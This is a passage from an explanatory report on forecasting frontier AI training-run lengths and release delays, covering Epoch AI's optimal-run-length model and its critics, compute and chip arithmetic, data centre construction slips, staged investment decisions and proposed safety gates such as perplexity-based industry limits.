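Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that developers do not usually plan a run by fixing the last day and working backwards, and that researchers are often happy to wait longer for a result. They defend the fixed deadline by pointing to competition among many labs that start runs at different times. In any quarter, they argue, the lab that releases the model with the most compute will be the one whose run started closest to the optimal length of time before that quarter. Labs that train for much longer or shorter will fall behind, so the leading runs will be roughly the optimal length even if no lab has calculated it.

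Economists have long used a similar argument to treat firms as if they maximised profit. It works well when there are many competitors, when they are otherwise alike, and when mistakes are expensive. Frontier AI has few competitors, and they differ greatly in how much they can spend. Falcon-180B, a model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, came out in September 2023 after 180 days of training. Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.0 Ultra came out three months later, after 100 days of training but, on Epoch AI's estimates, with 13 times as much compute. Falcon's run was closer to the 8.6-month limit, but the extra time mattered very little compared with Google's larger stock of chips.

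Mistakes in timing also do little harm. If the best length is 8.6 months, a developer that trains for three months still gets about two thirds of the maximum, and it can make up the rest by spending 50% more. That is a small increase for companies whose budgets triple or quadruple in a year. So competition probably rules out runs of several years, where the loss becomes severe, but it gives developers little reason to extend a three-month run towards nine months.

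The six largest runs on Epoch AI's list fit this reading. If competition selected for the best length, the largest runs should have clustered around it, but they clustered around three months instead. A defender of the model could answer that three months was the best length because progress was faster than anyone had estimated. That would require hardware and algorithms together to improve more than fiftyfold a year, which is barely possible at the top of Ho and colleagues' range. The model can fit any length from three months to three years depending on the rate of progress, which is badly measured, so it is not much of a guide to developers' behaviour.

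### The 2023 test

*Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* is a 2023 post on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and reasoning. It came out of a programme in which Epoch AI's researchers mentored students from the Harvard AI Safety Team, so Epoch AI helped with a critique of its own model. The post combined several of Epoch AI's datasets into a list of 746 training runs. Most of them had no recorded length, and most of the analysis used only 95.

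The post first checked whether any run had lasted longer than the model allows. The longest run in the data lasted 4,320 hours, or six months. That exceeds the shortest of the four limits tested, 5.4 months, but not the other three, which are 9.1, 10.0 and 42.6 months. Two of these limits differ from the figures in Epoch AI's article because the post used a newer estimate of algorithmic progress. Both can be reproduced by assuming that the necessary compute halves every nine months, the rate in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022). With the older rate, the shortest limit is 6.5 months, which the six-month run does not exceed. The one clear failure that the post found for the model therefore depends on which estimate of algorithmic progress is used.

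It also depends on how one counts the days. The post dates its longest run to 2019, and the length matches OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play the video game Dota 2. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reported 180 days of training, spread over ten months by restarts and returns to earlier versions. Epoch AI's later list gives 296 days, or 9.7 months, which is the time from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019. The model is about elapsed time, because the developer's chips age whether or not they are in use. By that count, OpenAI Five also exceeded the 9.1-month limit and came close to the 10-month one.

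OpenAI Five also fits the model poorly in other ways. OpenAI trained it on machines rented from Google's cloud service, which the model does not properly handle, and kept changing the system during training. Berner and colleagues describe more than twenty operations, which they called surgery, to transfer the trained system to new code or a new version of the game. These let OpenAI benefit, at least in part, from better methods without starting again. When OpenAI later trained a new copy from scratch with the final code, that copy needed about a fifth of the training to beat the original in 98% of games. The gain from starting late was therefore large, as the model predicts. But OpenAI could not have obtained it by waiting, because it developed the final code during the ten-month run.

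The post next tested whether developers choose their chips as the model assumes. A developer that times its start to get better hardware should use the best chips on sale. On average, the runs in the data used a GPU released 2.54 years earlier, with about half the price-performance of the best one available. The average age was almost the same for runs of more than 100 hours, and it was three years for runs above 10^20 FLOP. This is hard to reconcile with developers waiting for better hardware. The model leaves out a simple explanation, which is that a lab can reuse chips it already owns without paying for them again.

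However, the threshold of 10^20 FLOP is very low, since GPT-4 used about 200,000 times as much. Sevilla and colleagues were writing about the most compute-intensive models of their day, and a sample of mostly far smaller runs is weak evidence about how OpenAI or Google plan their training runs.

If developers trade running time against hardware quality, longer runs should use worse chips than shorter runs that end at about the same time. The post found no such relationship in the whole dataset, and none within any single year except 2016, which had only four runs. But the effect would be hard to see. If price-performance improves by 32% a year, starting two months earlier lowers it by about 5%, while differences in the chips' age were enough to change it by a factor of two.

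The post also reports that longer runs delivered much more compute per dollar. Among runs of more than 100 hours, one quantity accounted for 85% of the variation in the other. According to the post, this means that developers could have got more for their money by training for longer, and so were not trying to get the most. The correlation is partly true by definition, however. The post calculated compute by multiplying the length of a run by the number of chips, their top speed and a constant of 0.3, since chips rarely work at full speed. It then divided by the price of the chips. The number of chips cancels out, which leaves

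compute per dollar = length × 0.3 × speed of one chip / price of one chip

Both quantities being compared depend on the length of the training run. Since the runs differed in length by several orders of magnitude and the chips differed much less, a strong correlation was almost certain, as is partly conceded in the post. The lengths themselves are better evidence. If developers were aiming for the most compute per dollar by a deadline, they would all have chosen roughly the same length, but the lengths varied widely.

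Two of the post's objections need no data. The first is that price-performance rises in jumps, because chipmakers release a new generation only every one or two years. A developer that delays a three-month run by a few weeks will usually find the same chips on sale. Sevilla and colleagues had considered this and expected it to change the best run length by a few months at most. The second objection is that chips keep their value after a run ends. The model counts their full price against a single run, which makes a short run on many chips look wasteful. A company that will reuse the chips for its next model, or to serve customers, pays only for the time the run takes. Its best option can then be a short run on as many chips as possible, up to the point where adding more no longer speeds up training.

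The post also drew on replies from researchers, though many of those contacted by email did not answer and many of the others said they could not discuss the subject. The fullest replies came from people on the chat server of EleutherAI, a group that trains openly available models. They said that progress in hardware and algorithms was too hard to predict for anyone to plan a run around it. They also claimed that OpenAI had changed the chips for GPT-4 partway through, which lengthened the run, and said that adopting new training methods during a run could do the same. The GPT-4 account is second-hand, but if it is right, better technology lengthened that run, whereas in Epoch AI's model faster progress always shortens runs.

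The post, based on about 50 hours of work, gave a probability of over 95% that the model misdescribes past decisions and 85% that it will continue to do so. It still described the model's limits on run length as plausible. It also proposed its own rough limit of about six months for any run before 2030, based on the longest run in the data. A line through each year's longest run pointed to 4,758 hours in 2030, or roughly six and a half months.

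### Epoch AI's reply

In a later comment on *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”*, a member of Epoch AI still thought the original argument was coherent and expected a limit of about a year to be "roughly binding" while hardware and algorithms kept improving at recent rates. But the commenter's understanding was that developers decide when to stop mostly by weighing the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they would lose by releasing late, rather than by following that argument.

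Newer data in the comment showed that training runs of notable models had lengthened by about 30% a year over the past decade, and that large recent ones such as Llama 3 often took up to 90 days. At that rate, runs would last nine months by the end of the decade. Emberson and Edelman's trend reaches much the same limit sooner because it is based on a different set of models. Epoch AI's broadest figure, for notable models since 2010, is growth of only 20% a year. Starting from Llama 3.1's 89 days, training times would reach 8.6 months in late 2027 at 40% annual growth and in mid-2030 at 20%.

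The account of developers' motives is second-hand, like the EleutherAI members' remarks, but it fits the evidence better than the fixed deadline does. It explains why runs end well before the limit, since the model improves more and more slowly as training goes on while the disadvantage of being late keeps growing. It is also consistent with the use of old chips, which a lab may well accept if it cares more about getting the model out than about compute per dollar. But if this account is right, a forecaster can no longer calculate the length of a run from a few published growth rates, because the length depends on how fast the model is improving, which only the developer can see and only finds out during the run.

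### A late start without a late model

The upper limit is still usable, though partly because no developer has come close enough to test it. Every language model on Epoch AI's list finished training within six months, which would fit a one-year limit equally well if developers had stopped for reasons unrelated to chips or algorithms. The limit is most useful for judging whether a run has begun. If training takes at most 8.6 months and testing another two, a release date more than eleven months away is probably for a model whose main run has not started. Such a date should be trusted less than one for a model already in training.

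Neither the limit nor the rule for choosing a start date can predict slip, because the calculation assumes that the developer finishes on time, so every delay makes the run smaller and leaves slip at zero. Suppose Alder's chips arrive late, and it starts training on 1 June 2027 instead of in mid-March. In the 6.5-month version of the model, Alder trains for four months, ends up with about 90% of the effective compute it could have had, and still releases on 1 December.

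A real developer might do that. It might also insist on the full 6.5 months, finish training in mid-December and release the model about two and a half months late. A forecaster can't tell which will happen from the growth rates of hardware, budgets and algorithms, because they are the same in both cases. The choice depends on how good the model is in October and how much Alder would lose by waiting, and Alder will decide after seeing the results, as staged-decision models assume.

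## From an announced size to a date: compute, chips and data centres

To use the fixed-deadline model, a forecaster needs an end date to count back from. If a developer has announced only a size, the forecaster has to estimate that date by working out how much compute the training run needs, how long a given number of chips would take to supply it, and when those chips will be running. The first two steps are simple arithmetic, although developers rarely publish all the numbers involved. The third depends on data centre construction, which outsiders can follow in satellite images.

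### From parameters to compute

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each parameter that helps to process a token costs about six floating-point operations during training. The model needs a multiplication and an addition to make its prediction, and the training program needs about four more operations to work out how to adjust the parameter. This gives the usual rule of thumb:

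training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, uses all 405 billion parameters for every token, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Many newer models are mixtures of experts. Their layers contain many smaller networks, called experts, and the model sends each token to only a few of them. The active parameters are the ones that process a given token. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) gives the example of a model with 16 trillion parameters, of which 2 trillion are active. Training it on 42 trillion tokens would take about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Using all 16 trillion parameters in the formula would overestimate the compute by a factor of eight.

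Musk's figure of 6 trillion parameters for Grok 5 implies 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP if every parameter is active and the model trains on 42 trillion tokens, but only 1.9 × 10^26 if one parameter in eight is active. Developers also choose the number of tokens, and some train a smaller model on more text because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

### From compute to days

The length of the run depends on how fast the chips get through the work:

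duration = training compute / (chips × speed of one chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of the chips' top speed that goes into useful arithmetic. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. An Nvidia H100 can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 of them would complete a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in

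5 × 10^26 / (100,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4) = 1.26 × 10^7 seconds

or about 146 days. With 200,000 chips the run takes about 73 days, provided that utilisation stays the same. It often falls in larger clusters, where more chips have to exchange results, and at 35% the run would take 84 days.

The next table shows the length of the run in days for a model with 2 trillion active parameters on 100,000 H100s.

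| Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | 30% utilisation | 40% utilisation | 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 trillion | 2.5 × 10^26 | 98 | 73 | 59 |
| 42 trillion | 5 × 10^26 | 195 | 146 | 117 |
| 83 trillion | 10^27 | 390 | 293 | 234 |

The longest of these runs takes more than six times as long as the shortest, yet a developer could truthfully announce the same model size and number of chips for all nine.

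The length of a run also depends on the precision of its arithmetic. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, most frontier runs now use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast. That could cut the 146 days to 73, but the real saving is probably smaller because developers usually keep some steps at higher precision.

Reinforcement learning (RL) has the opposite effect. The model has to write out long attempts at each task, and the speed of the chips' memory limits how quickly it can do so. Dean assumes 35% utilisation for pretraining and only 20% for post-training. In the example, adding 10^26 FLOP of RL, a fifth of the pretraining compute, would take another 59 days at 20% utilisation, or two fifths of the pretraining time.

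Real runs also lose time for reasons that are hard to foresee. Meta used up to about 16,000 H100s to train Llama 3.1 405B. At 40% utilisation, that many chips would have finished in about 70 days, but Epoch AI lists the run at 89 days. Machine failures and periods with fewer chips probably explain most of the difference.

### Forecasting runs from the supply of chips

If forecasters know how many chips a developer will have in a given year, they can reverse the calculation and estimate how large a run it could complete and by when. Dean did this in April 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress centred on a fictional American company, OpenBrain.

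Dean began with the world's stock of AI chips, measured in H100-equivalents (the computing capacity of one H100). Chips were becoming 1.35 times as efficient each year, and Dean expected production to grow 1.65-fold a year, limited mainly by the supply of fast memory and the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor. Together these rates would raise the stock from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. Dean then estimated what share of the stock the leading company would use and how much of that would go to training.

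| Run | Training period | World stock (H100-equivalents) | Company's share | Share used for training | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | October 2024 to May 2025 | 10 million | 6% | 40% | 10^27 |
| Agent-1 | July 2025 to February 2026 | 18 million | 9% | 40% | 4 × 10^27 |
| Agent-2 | April 2026 to March 2027 | 38 million | 14% | 36% | 2 × 10^28 |
| Agent-3 | March to August 2027 | 60 million | 16% | 24% | 10^28 more |
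| Agent-4 | August to December 2027 | 80 million | 18% | 20% | 10^28 more |

Multiplying the three shares gives about 650,000 H100-equivalents for Agent-1. Running them for eight months at 30% utilisation gives 4 × 10^27 FLOP. Agent-3 and Agent-4 don't need a large new pretraining run, because OpenBrain makes them by continuing to train its existing model.

Dean's forecast of the chip supply has held up well. Dean expected a stock of 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI counts 20.2 million sold by then. Dean also projected that the leading company would spend $30 billion to $40 billion on compute in 2026, and OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion.

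But the training runs seem to have been much smaller than Dean expected. Grok 3, the largest run on Epoch AI's list of training times, used about a third of the compute forecast for Agent-0. Anthropic says most of its 2026 models stayed below a certain level of compute, and the forecast for Agent-1 is forty times that level. Developers may have completed larger runs without disclosing them, so the comparison is not conclusive.

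The most likely mistake is the 40% of compute that Dean allotted to training runs. Denain and Wu found that OpenAI used only 9.6% of its research compute budget on the final runs for released models. Using 9.6% instead lowers Agent-1's training compute to about 10^27 FLOP. That is still too high, because OpenAI divided its share among several models and also needed compute to serve customers. Dean called the section on how companies divide their compute a best guess, unlike the better-informed section on chip production.

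Agent-1 would also have been too big for any one data centre. The largest site that Epoch AI knew of at the end of 2025 had about 470,000 H100-equivalents. Dean expected companies to spread their largest runs over two or three sites, and Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a network that links its Fairwater data centres in different states for this purpose.

A forecaster who knows where a developer will train can use that site's capacity instead of the world's stock of chips. In late November 2026, Epoch AI put xAI's Colossus 2 at 1.475 million H100-equivalents. If xAI devoted all of them to a run of 10^28 FLOP from 1 December, at 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, the run would finish in mid-June 2027. Epoch AI expects another building to bring the site to 1.82 million in late February. If xAI waited for it, the run would take 160 days and end in early August, so xAI would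 do better to start at once and add the new chips when they arrive. This gives the earliest plausible date, since it assumes that xAI uses the whole site for one run and that the new building is ready on time.

### How late the largest sites have been

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave the months in which five American sites would probably reach one gigawatt, enough power for about a million homes. Epoch AI has since updated its histories of these sites (*Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, *Colossus 2*, *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, *Meta Prometheus* and *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*). The histories mostly give the power of the computing equipment alone, which Epoch AI usually multiplies by 1.2 or 1.4 to allow for cooling and other needs. The slip ratios below are measured from the date of the forecast, 4 November 2025, and use the middle of each forecast month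 as the predicted date.

| Site | Forecast for one gigawatt | Later estimate | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | January 2026 | March 2026 | 1.9 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | February 2026 | June 2026 | 2.2 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | March 2026 (borderline) | Not reached by late November | Over 2.9 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | May 2026 | Not reached by late November | Over 2.0 |
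| Abilene, Texas | July 2026 | November 2026 | 1.4 |

None of the five sites reached a gigawatt in the forecast month, even though all were under construction and the forecasts were made less than nine months ahead. A longer-range forecast has slipped too. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be fully operational by September 2027, but *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now projects the second quarter of 2028.

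Some of the lateness may be measurement error. Epoch AI usually can't see when a building starts operating, so it assumes a start about 150 days after the roof is finished, or later if cooling or power equipment is still missing. It expects its dates for record-setting sites to be within three months of the actual date 80% of the time, and allows six months for other sites. It has also revised its view of what some sites contain. In April 2026, according to its *Changelog*, it removed several buildings from its estimate for Prometheus after an industry expert said they were not part of the AI site. But random errors should have made some sites look early, and none did.

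Building at this scale has been fast. Colossus 2 took about 15 months to go from the first clearing of land to one gigawatt, New Carlisle took 25 and Abilene took 29. xAI had projected 12 months for Colossus 2.

The pace can also change within one site. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reported that the builder, Crusoe, finished the first two buildings at Abilene in 12 months, faster than any others Cleanview had measured. The next two were due in March 2026, according to building permits. Cleanview found them still offline in June, although Epoch AI estimates that they began operating in late May. Oracle, which owns the chips, said on 10 September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings. A forecaster who extended the early pace to the whole site would have been several months too optimistic.

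### Competing counts of delayed data centres

In spring 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that about 40% of the American AI data centres due that year were likely to be more than three months late. Its data came from SynMax, which sells satellite analysis to investors and energy traders. SynMax records when builders clear the land and put up the first structure, then compares these dates with the histories of finished projects to estimate when a site will open. SynMax says in *You Knew Before the Financial Times Did* that it uses no permits or interviews.

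One of the late sites was Shackelford in Texas, a ten-building campus for OpenAI promised for the second half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* reports that images from early April showed work on only one building, and that SynMax thought 2027 was more realistic. OpenAI, however, said its building programme was "on schedule", Oracle said each of its sites for OpenAI was on time, and SB Energy said the same of another OpenAI site in Milam County.

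Oracle's denial is hard to accept for Shackelford. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* cites a state filing that gives February 2027 as the end of construction on the first building, and allows another six months to fit it out. Oracle can be on time only if it is using a later schedule than the one the newspaper reported. SynMax complains that companies often change their dates without saying so, and it now records both the original date and the current one.

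Another research firm, Sightline Climate, was the source of a more dramatic claim, that half of the US capacity due in 2026 would be delayed or cancelled. In February, Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported that Sightline had found no sign of construction on up to 11 gigawatts due that year, while 5 gigawatts were being built. Sightline thought as many as half of the projects could face delays, but it had recorded only nine cancellations. Bloomberg used Sightline's data in April, and other outlets then ran headlines about cancelled data centres.

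Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) disputed Sightline's analysis in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, written for SemiAnalysis, which sells a competing dataset. They argued that Sightline had missed much of the real construction, since the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than 5 gigawatts for themselves. They also argued that most of the supposedly late capacity never had a realistic chance of opening in 2026, because its promoters had announced it without financing, a power connection or equipment. SemiAnalysis had left such projects out. Over six months, its forecast of what the largest cloud companies would build for themselves by the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1%, and its forecast for leased sites by less than 5%.

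The firms' figures can all be right, because they measure different things.

| Firm | What it counts | What its figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 99 large AI data centres, mostly in the US and with construction under way, holding about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity | Capacity of each site by date |
| SynMax | More than 2,600 data-centre projects at 680 locations | Progress on the ground against the date that the company or an industry database gives |
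| Sightline Climate | Announced data-centre projects, including 110 that were due in 2025 | Capacity due in a year that has no construction yet |
| SemiAnalysis | North American capacity, site by site, without projects it considers speculative | Changes in its own forecast |

The share of sites that are late also differs from the share of capacity that is missing. SynMax's *Paper GWs vs. Real Progress* forecast that 2026 would end at least 4 gigawatts (about 18%) short of a 22.6-gigawatt target.

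SemiAnalysis's steady forecast shows that delays had not surprised the firm, but it is little evidence of whether companies kept their own dates. SynMax's comparison is closer to what a forecaster needs, although it predicts lateness rather than counting missed dates. Sightline has a result for a completed year, 2025, when more than a quarter of the 110 projects due were delayed.

To tell serious projects from speculative ones, Knuhtsen and colleagues look for secured land, a definite source of power and approved permits. They regard a project as past the riskiest stage when it has at least two of the three. Even large, well-funded projects can fail this test. In June 2026 Oracle told investors that it would deliver a New Mexico site for OpenAI in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis expects 2029, because the site depends on a gas pipeline that still needs federal approval. Inexperienced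 builders can also be late even when they work quickly. In New Jersey, DataOne promised the first 50 megawatts of a site for the cloud company Nebius in four months and took ten or eleven, a slip ratio of about 2.6.

### Why a finished data centre does not mean a finished run

With all eight buildings operating, Abilene has about 1.02 million H100-equivalents. At 40% utilisation, they could complete the 5 × 10^26 FLOP run in about 14 days. If OpenAI gave the run a tenth of the site, it would take 144 days. The date therefore depends much more on how OpenAI divides the chips than on whether the last building opens in July or November.

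Training has to compete with paying customers for chips. Dean estimated that in 2024 OpenAI used about a third of its compute to serve customers, 40% for training, and 20% to generate artificial training data. Dean also expected the leading company's experiments to grow from 4% of its compute in 2024 to 35% by late 2027, when training would get only 20%. A larger data centre may therefore lead to more experiments instead of a larger model. Jaeho Lee (2025), in Epoch AI's *Today's largest data center …*, calculated that Fairwater Atlanta could repeat GPT-4's training about 23 times a month, and noted that such sites let companies run more experiments as well as larger ones.

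Several companies, sometimes competitors, may share a site. Microsoft intends its Fairwater network to serve OpenAI, its own advanced AI team and its Copilot assistants. Besides Anthropic, the programming company Cursor also has access to chips at Colossus 2. SynMax's *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (2026) reported that Google had agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs there until June 2029, about a quarter of the number installed when the report appeared. If xAI can use only half of Colossus 2 for the 10^28 FLOP run, the run will take 397 days from December instead of 198, and finish at the beginning of 2028 instead of in June 2027. Outsiders often can't correct for sharing, because the contracts are private and Epoch AI sometimes doesn't know who uses a site or how much of it they use.

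A data centre can also be finished on time but go to a different tenant. OpenAI dropped a planned expansion at Abilene in March 2026, and Crusoe found a new tenant, Microsoft. Conversely, a developer whose new site is late can move a run to an older one by taking chips away from customers or experiments. Whether it does depends on how promising the run looks at that point and how much revenue the developer would have to give up.

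## Models in which developers decide in stages

Staged-decision models assign a probability to every choice a developer might make at each stage. They draw on economic research into how companies invest when returns are uncertain.

### The value of being able to stop

An option is the right, but not the obligation, to do something later. *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), a textbook by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, applies the idea to investments that a company can postpone but can't undo. In one example, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 now, and next year the price will move to $300 or $100 with equal probability and stay there. At 10% interest, building today is worth $600 on average. Waiting a year, then building only if the price has risen, is worth $773, even though the company gives up a year's sales.

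An AI developer can do more than wait, because it can pay to find out. Suppose a training run costs $1 billion, and a trial with small models costs $0.1 billion beforehand. The finished model will be worth either $2.5 billion or $0.5 billion, with equal probability, and the trial reveals which. If the developer commits itself to both the trial and the run at the outset, the plan is worth

½ × 2.5 + ½ × 0.5 − 1 − 0.1 = $0.4 billion

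If it decides after the trial, it goes ahead only with the more valuable model, and the plan is worth

½ × (2.5 − 1) − 0.1 = $0.65 billion

The difference of $0.25 billion is the option value, which comes from a 50% chance of avoiding a $0.5 billion loss. It is the most that the developer should add to its trial budget for the ability to stop. The 50% matters more to a forecaster than the dollar amount, because even if the developer announces the run sincerely before the trial, there is an even chance that the run never takes place.

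In *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects* (1981), Kevin Roberts and Martin Weitzman studied projects that are paid for in stages, pay off only at the end, and become easier to value along the way. They found that a sponsor can be right to start such a project even when its expected cost is higher than its expected benefit. If the chance of the $2.5 billion model in the example falls to 20%, committing at once loses $0.2 billion on average, but deciding after the trial still gains $0.2 billion. A sensible developer would therefore pay for the trial knowing that the main run had an 80% chance of never happening. Targets announced before the small trials should therefore fail more often than targets announced after them.

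Large projects also take time to build, so developers spend the money gradually. Saman Majd and Robert Pindyck modelled this in *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions* (1987). Their company can't spend faster than a certain rate, earns nothing until the project is complete, and can stop and restart at no cost while the value of the finished project rises and falls. It should spend at full speed when that value is above a threshold and spend nothing when it is below. The threshold falls as the project advances, because less remains to be paid. If the developer has spent $0.8 billion of the $1 billion when it learns that its model will be worth only $0.5 billion, it should finish, since spending the last $0.2 billion gets it a model worth more than that. Any cancellations should therefore come early in the project. However, restarting an AI run isn't free if the chips have gone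 to someone else in the meantime.

The same logic applies to money the developer can't get back. If it already owns the chips and has no other use for them, stopping might save only $0.4 billion, and even the poor model is worth finishing. If paying customers are waiting for those chips, stopping saves much more.

Real trials also sometimes give wrong answers. If the trial is right 90% of the time, deciding afterwards is worth $0.55 billion instead of $0.65 billion. If it is right less than 75% of the time, the developer would go ahead even after a bad result, so the project plan would still include a review, but the review would not affect the decision.

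### Why uncertainty favours trials

The option is worth more when the outcomes are further apart. The finished model is worth $1.5 billion on average in every row of the next table.

| Value of the model if good or bad ($bn) | Committing at once ($bn) | Deciding after the trial ($bn) | Chance that the run is cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 or 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0% |
| 2.5 or 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 50% |
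| 2.9 or 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.85 | 50% |

In *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), Tewari, who works at a venture capital firm, proved a general version of this result for companies deciding whether to adopt AI. In the model, a company can install a system now, run a limited pilot, or wait a year and see how good AI has become. If average progress stays the same, greater uncertainty about future AI makes the pilot and the wait more valuable but doesn't change the value of installing immediately. Even then, a pilot beats waiting only if what the company learns from it is worth more than the pilot costs.

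Faster progress can also delay commitment. In Tewari's model, a company that adopts AI early gets only a fraction of the benefit of later improvements, because it has built its software and working methods around older AI. Ignoring what the company learns by using the system, faster expected progress favours waiting whenever the chance that adoption will pay next year exceeds that fraction. For example, if the chance is 80% and the fraction is 30%, faster expected progress gives the company more reason to wait.

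A developer planning a training run faces a similar choice, although Tewari's model does not include rivals. OpenAI could transfer its Dota 2 system to new code during training, so it benefited from much of the progress made after training began and had less reason to wait. A developer that has to fix its design at the start has more reason to wait. Faster progress can therefore delay the whole project in Tewari's model, while in the fixed-deadline model it changes only when a run starts, not when it ends.

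Epoch AI built both approaches into *GATE* (2025), a simulation of how AI automation might affect the world economy. (The name is an acronym unrelated to review gates.) In the standard version, an imaginary planner foresees how computing power will translate into automated work and chooses the best investment path. An optional addition makes that relationship uncertain and lets investors revise their beliefs as results come in. Epoch AI expected this uncertainty to discourage investment and slow automation. This is consistent with Tewari's result, since uncertainty can make large commitments less attractive and small trials more attractive.

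### From gates to dates

Forecasting a date requires knowing how likely a project is to pass each gate and how long a failure delays it. Suppose Alder has four gates before release: the small trials, a review during pretraining, tests of the base model, and safety tests. It has an 80% chance of passing each gate at the first attempt. After a failure, it spends two months on repairs and tries again with the same chance of passing. It has announced the date it will meet if nothing fails.

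With *n* gates, a probability *p* of passing and a cost of *c* months for each failure,

chance of meeting the date = *p*^*n*

mean slip = *n* × *c* × (1 − *p*) / *p*

Alder's chance of passing all four gates on the first try is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41%. It fails each gate an average of 0.25 times before passing, so it averages one failure over the four gates and a slip of two months.

| Slip | Probability |
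|---|---|
| None | 41% |
| 2 months | 33% |
| 4 months | 16% |
| 6 months | 7% |
| 8 months or more | 3% |

Meeting the date is the most likely single outcome, but Alder has a 59% chance of missing it. If Alder had added two months to the date before announcing it, it would have had a 74% chance of meeting it, and adding four months would have raised that to 90%. Outsiders seldom know how much padding a date includes. Cancellation is easy to add to the calculation. If Alder abandons the project after one failure in ten, the AI model has about a 9% chance of never appearing.

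All this assumes that failing one gate doesn't make Alder more likely to fail the next. In practice, one problem, such as bad data or an unreliable cluster, could cause trouble at every gate. The next table compares three assumptions, each of which gives Alder an overall 80% chance of passing any given gate at the first attempt.

| How failures are related | Chance of meeting the date | Mean slip | Chance of slipping six months or more | Mean slip if late |
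|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 41% | 2.0 months | 10% | 3.4 months |
| Half of projects are sound and pass each gate 95% of the time; half are troubled and pass 65% of the time | 50% | 2.4 months | 18% | 4.7 months |
| Alder passes all four gates at the first attempt or fails all four | 80% | 2.0 months | 20% | 10.0 months |

When failures share a cause, they are concentrated in fewer projects, so a project is more likely to meet its announced date but also more likely to be delayed for a long time. A forecaster who assumes that failures are unrelated will therefore underestimate both probabilities.

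Whether failures are related also changes how much one failure should matter. If they are unrelated, failing the first gate raises Alder's expected slip from two months to four, because it has lost two months and can still expect to lose two more. If some projects are sound and others troubled, the same failure raises the probability that Alder's project is troubled to 87.5%, and its expected slip rises from 2.4 months to 5.8.

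### Gates that developers have published

Most gates are private, but developers have described some of them in their safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says developers use these frameworks to name in advance the abilities that would pose an intolerable risk without enough safeguards. One is the ability to help people with only basic technical training make and use biological or chemical weapons. To test this, a developer might ask novices to simulate the main steps of an attack, some with the model's help and some without, and compare how well the two groups do. The frameworks also set out when the developer will test and how the results affect its decisions about development or release.

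Forecasters can learn from a framework what a gate is for, but they still have to estimate how likely the model is to trigger it and how long the extra safeguards would take.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a gate for the whole industry, based on pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text that it did not see in training. For each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*_N are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next,

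loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N) / *N*

A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero, and a model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so researchers also call the loss "log-perplexity".

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's losses and argued that developers should use this measure to compare models and set shared safety standards. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expected further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, and proposed "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross one until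 they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

Pachocki did not set the first limit, choose the milestone or name a referee. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) noted that several OpenAI staff quickly said they were not making a specific proposal. The same post points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, but one reads it as 1,300 tokens and the other as 1,800. If the first has a loss of 0.90 per token, the second has a loss of 0.65 and would already be past Pachocki's window. Measuring loss per word or per character would fix this, and OpenAI's staff said the adjustment was not hard.

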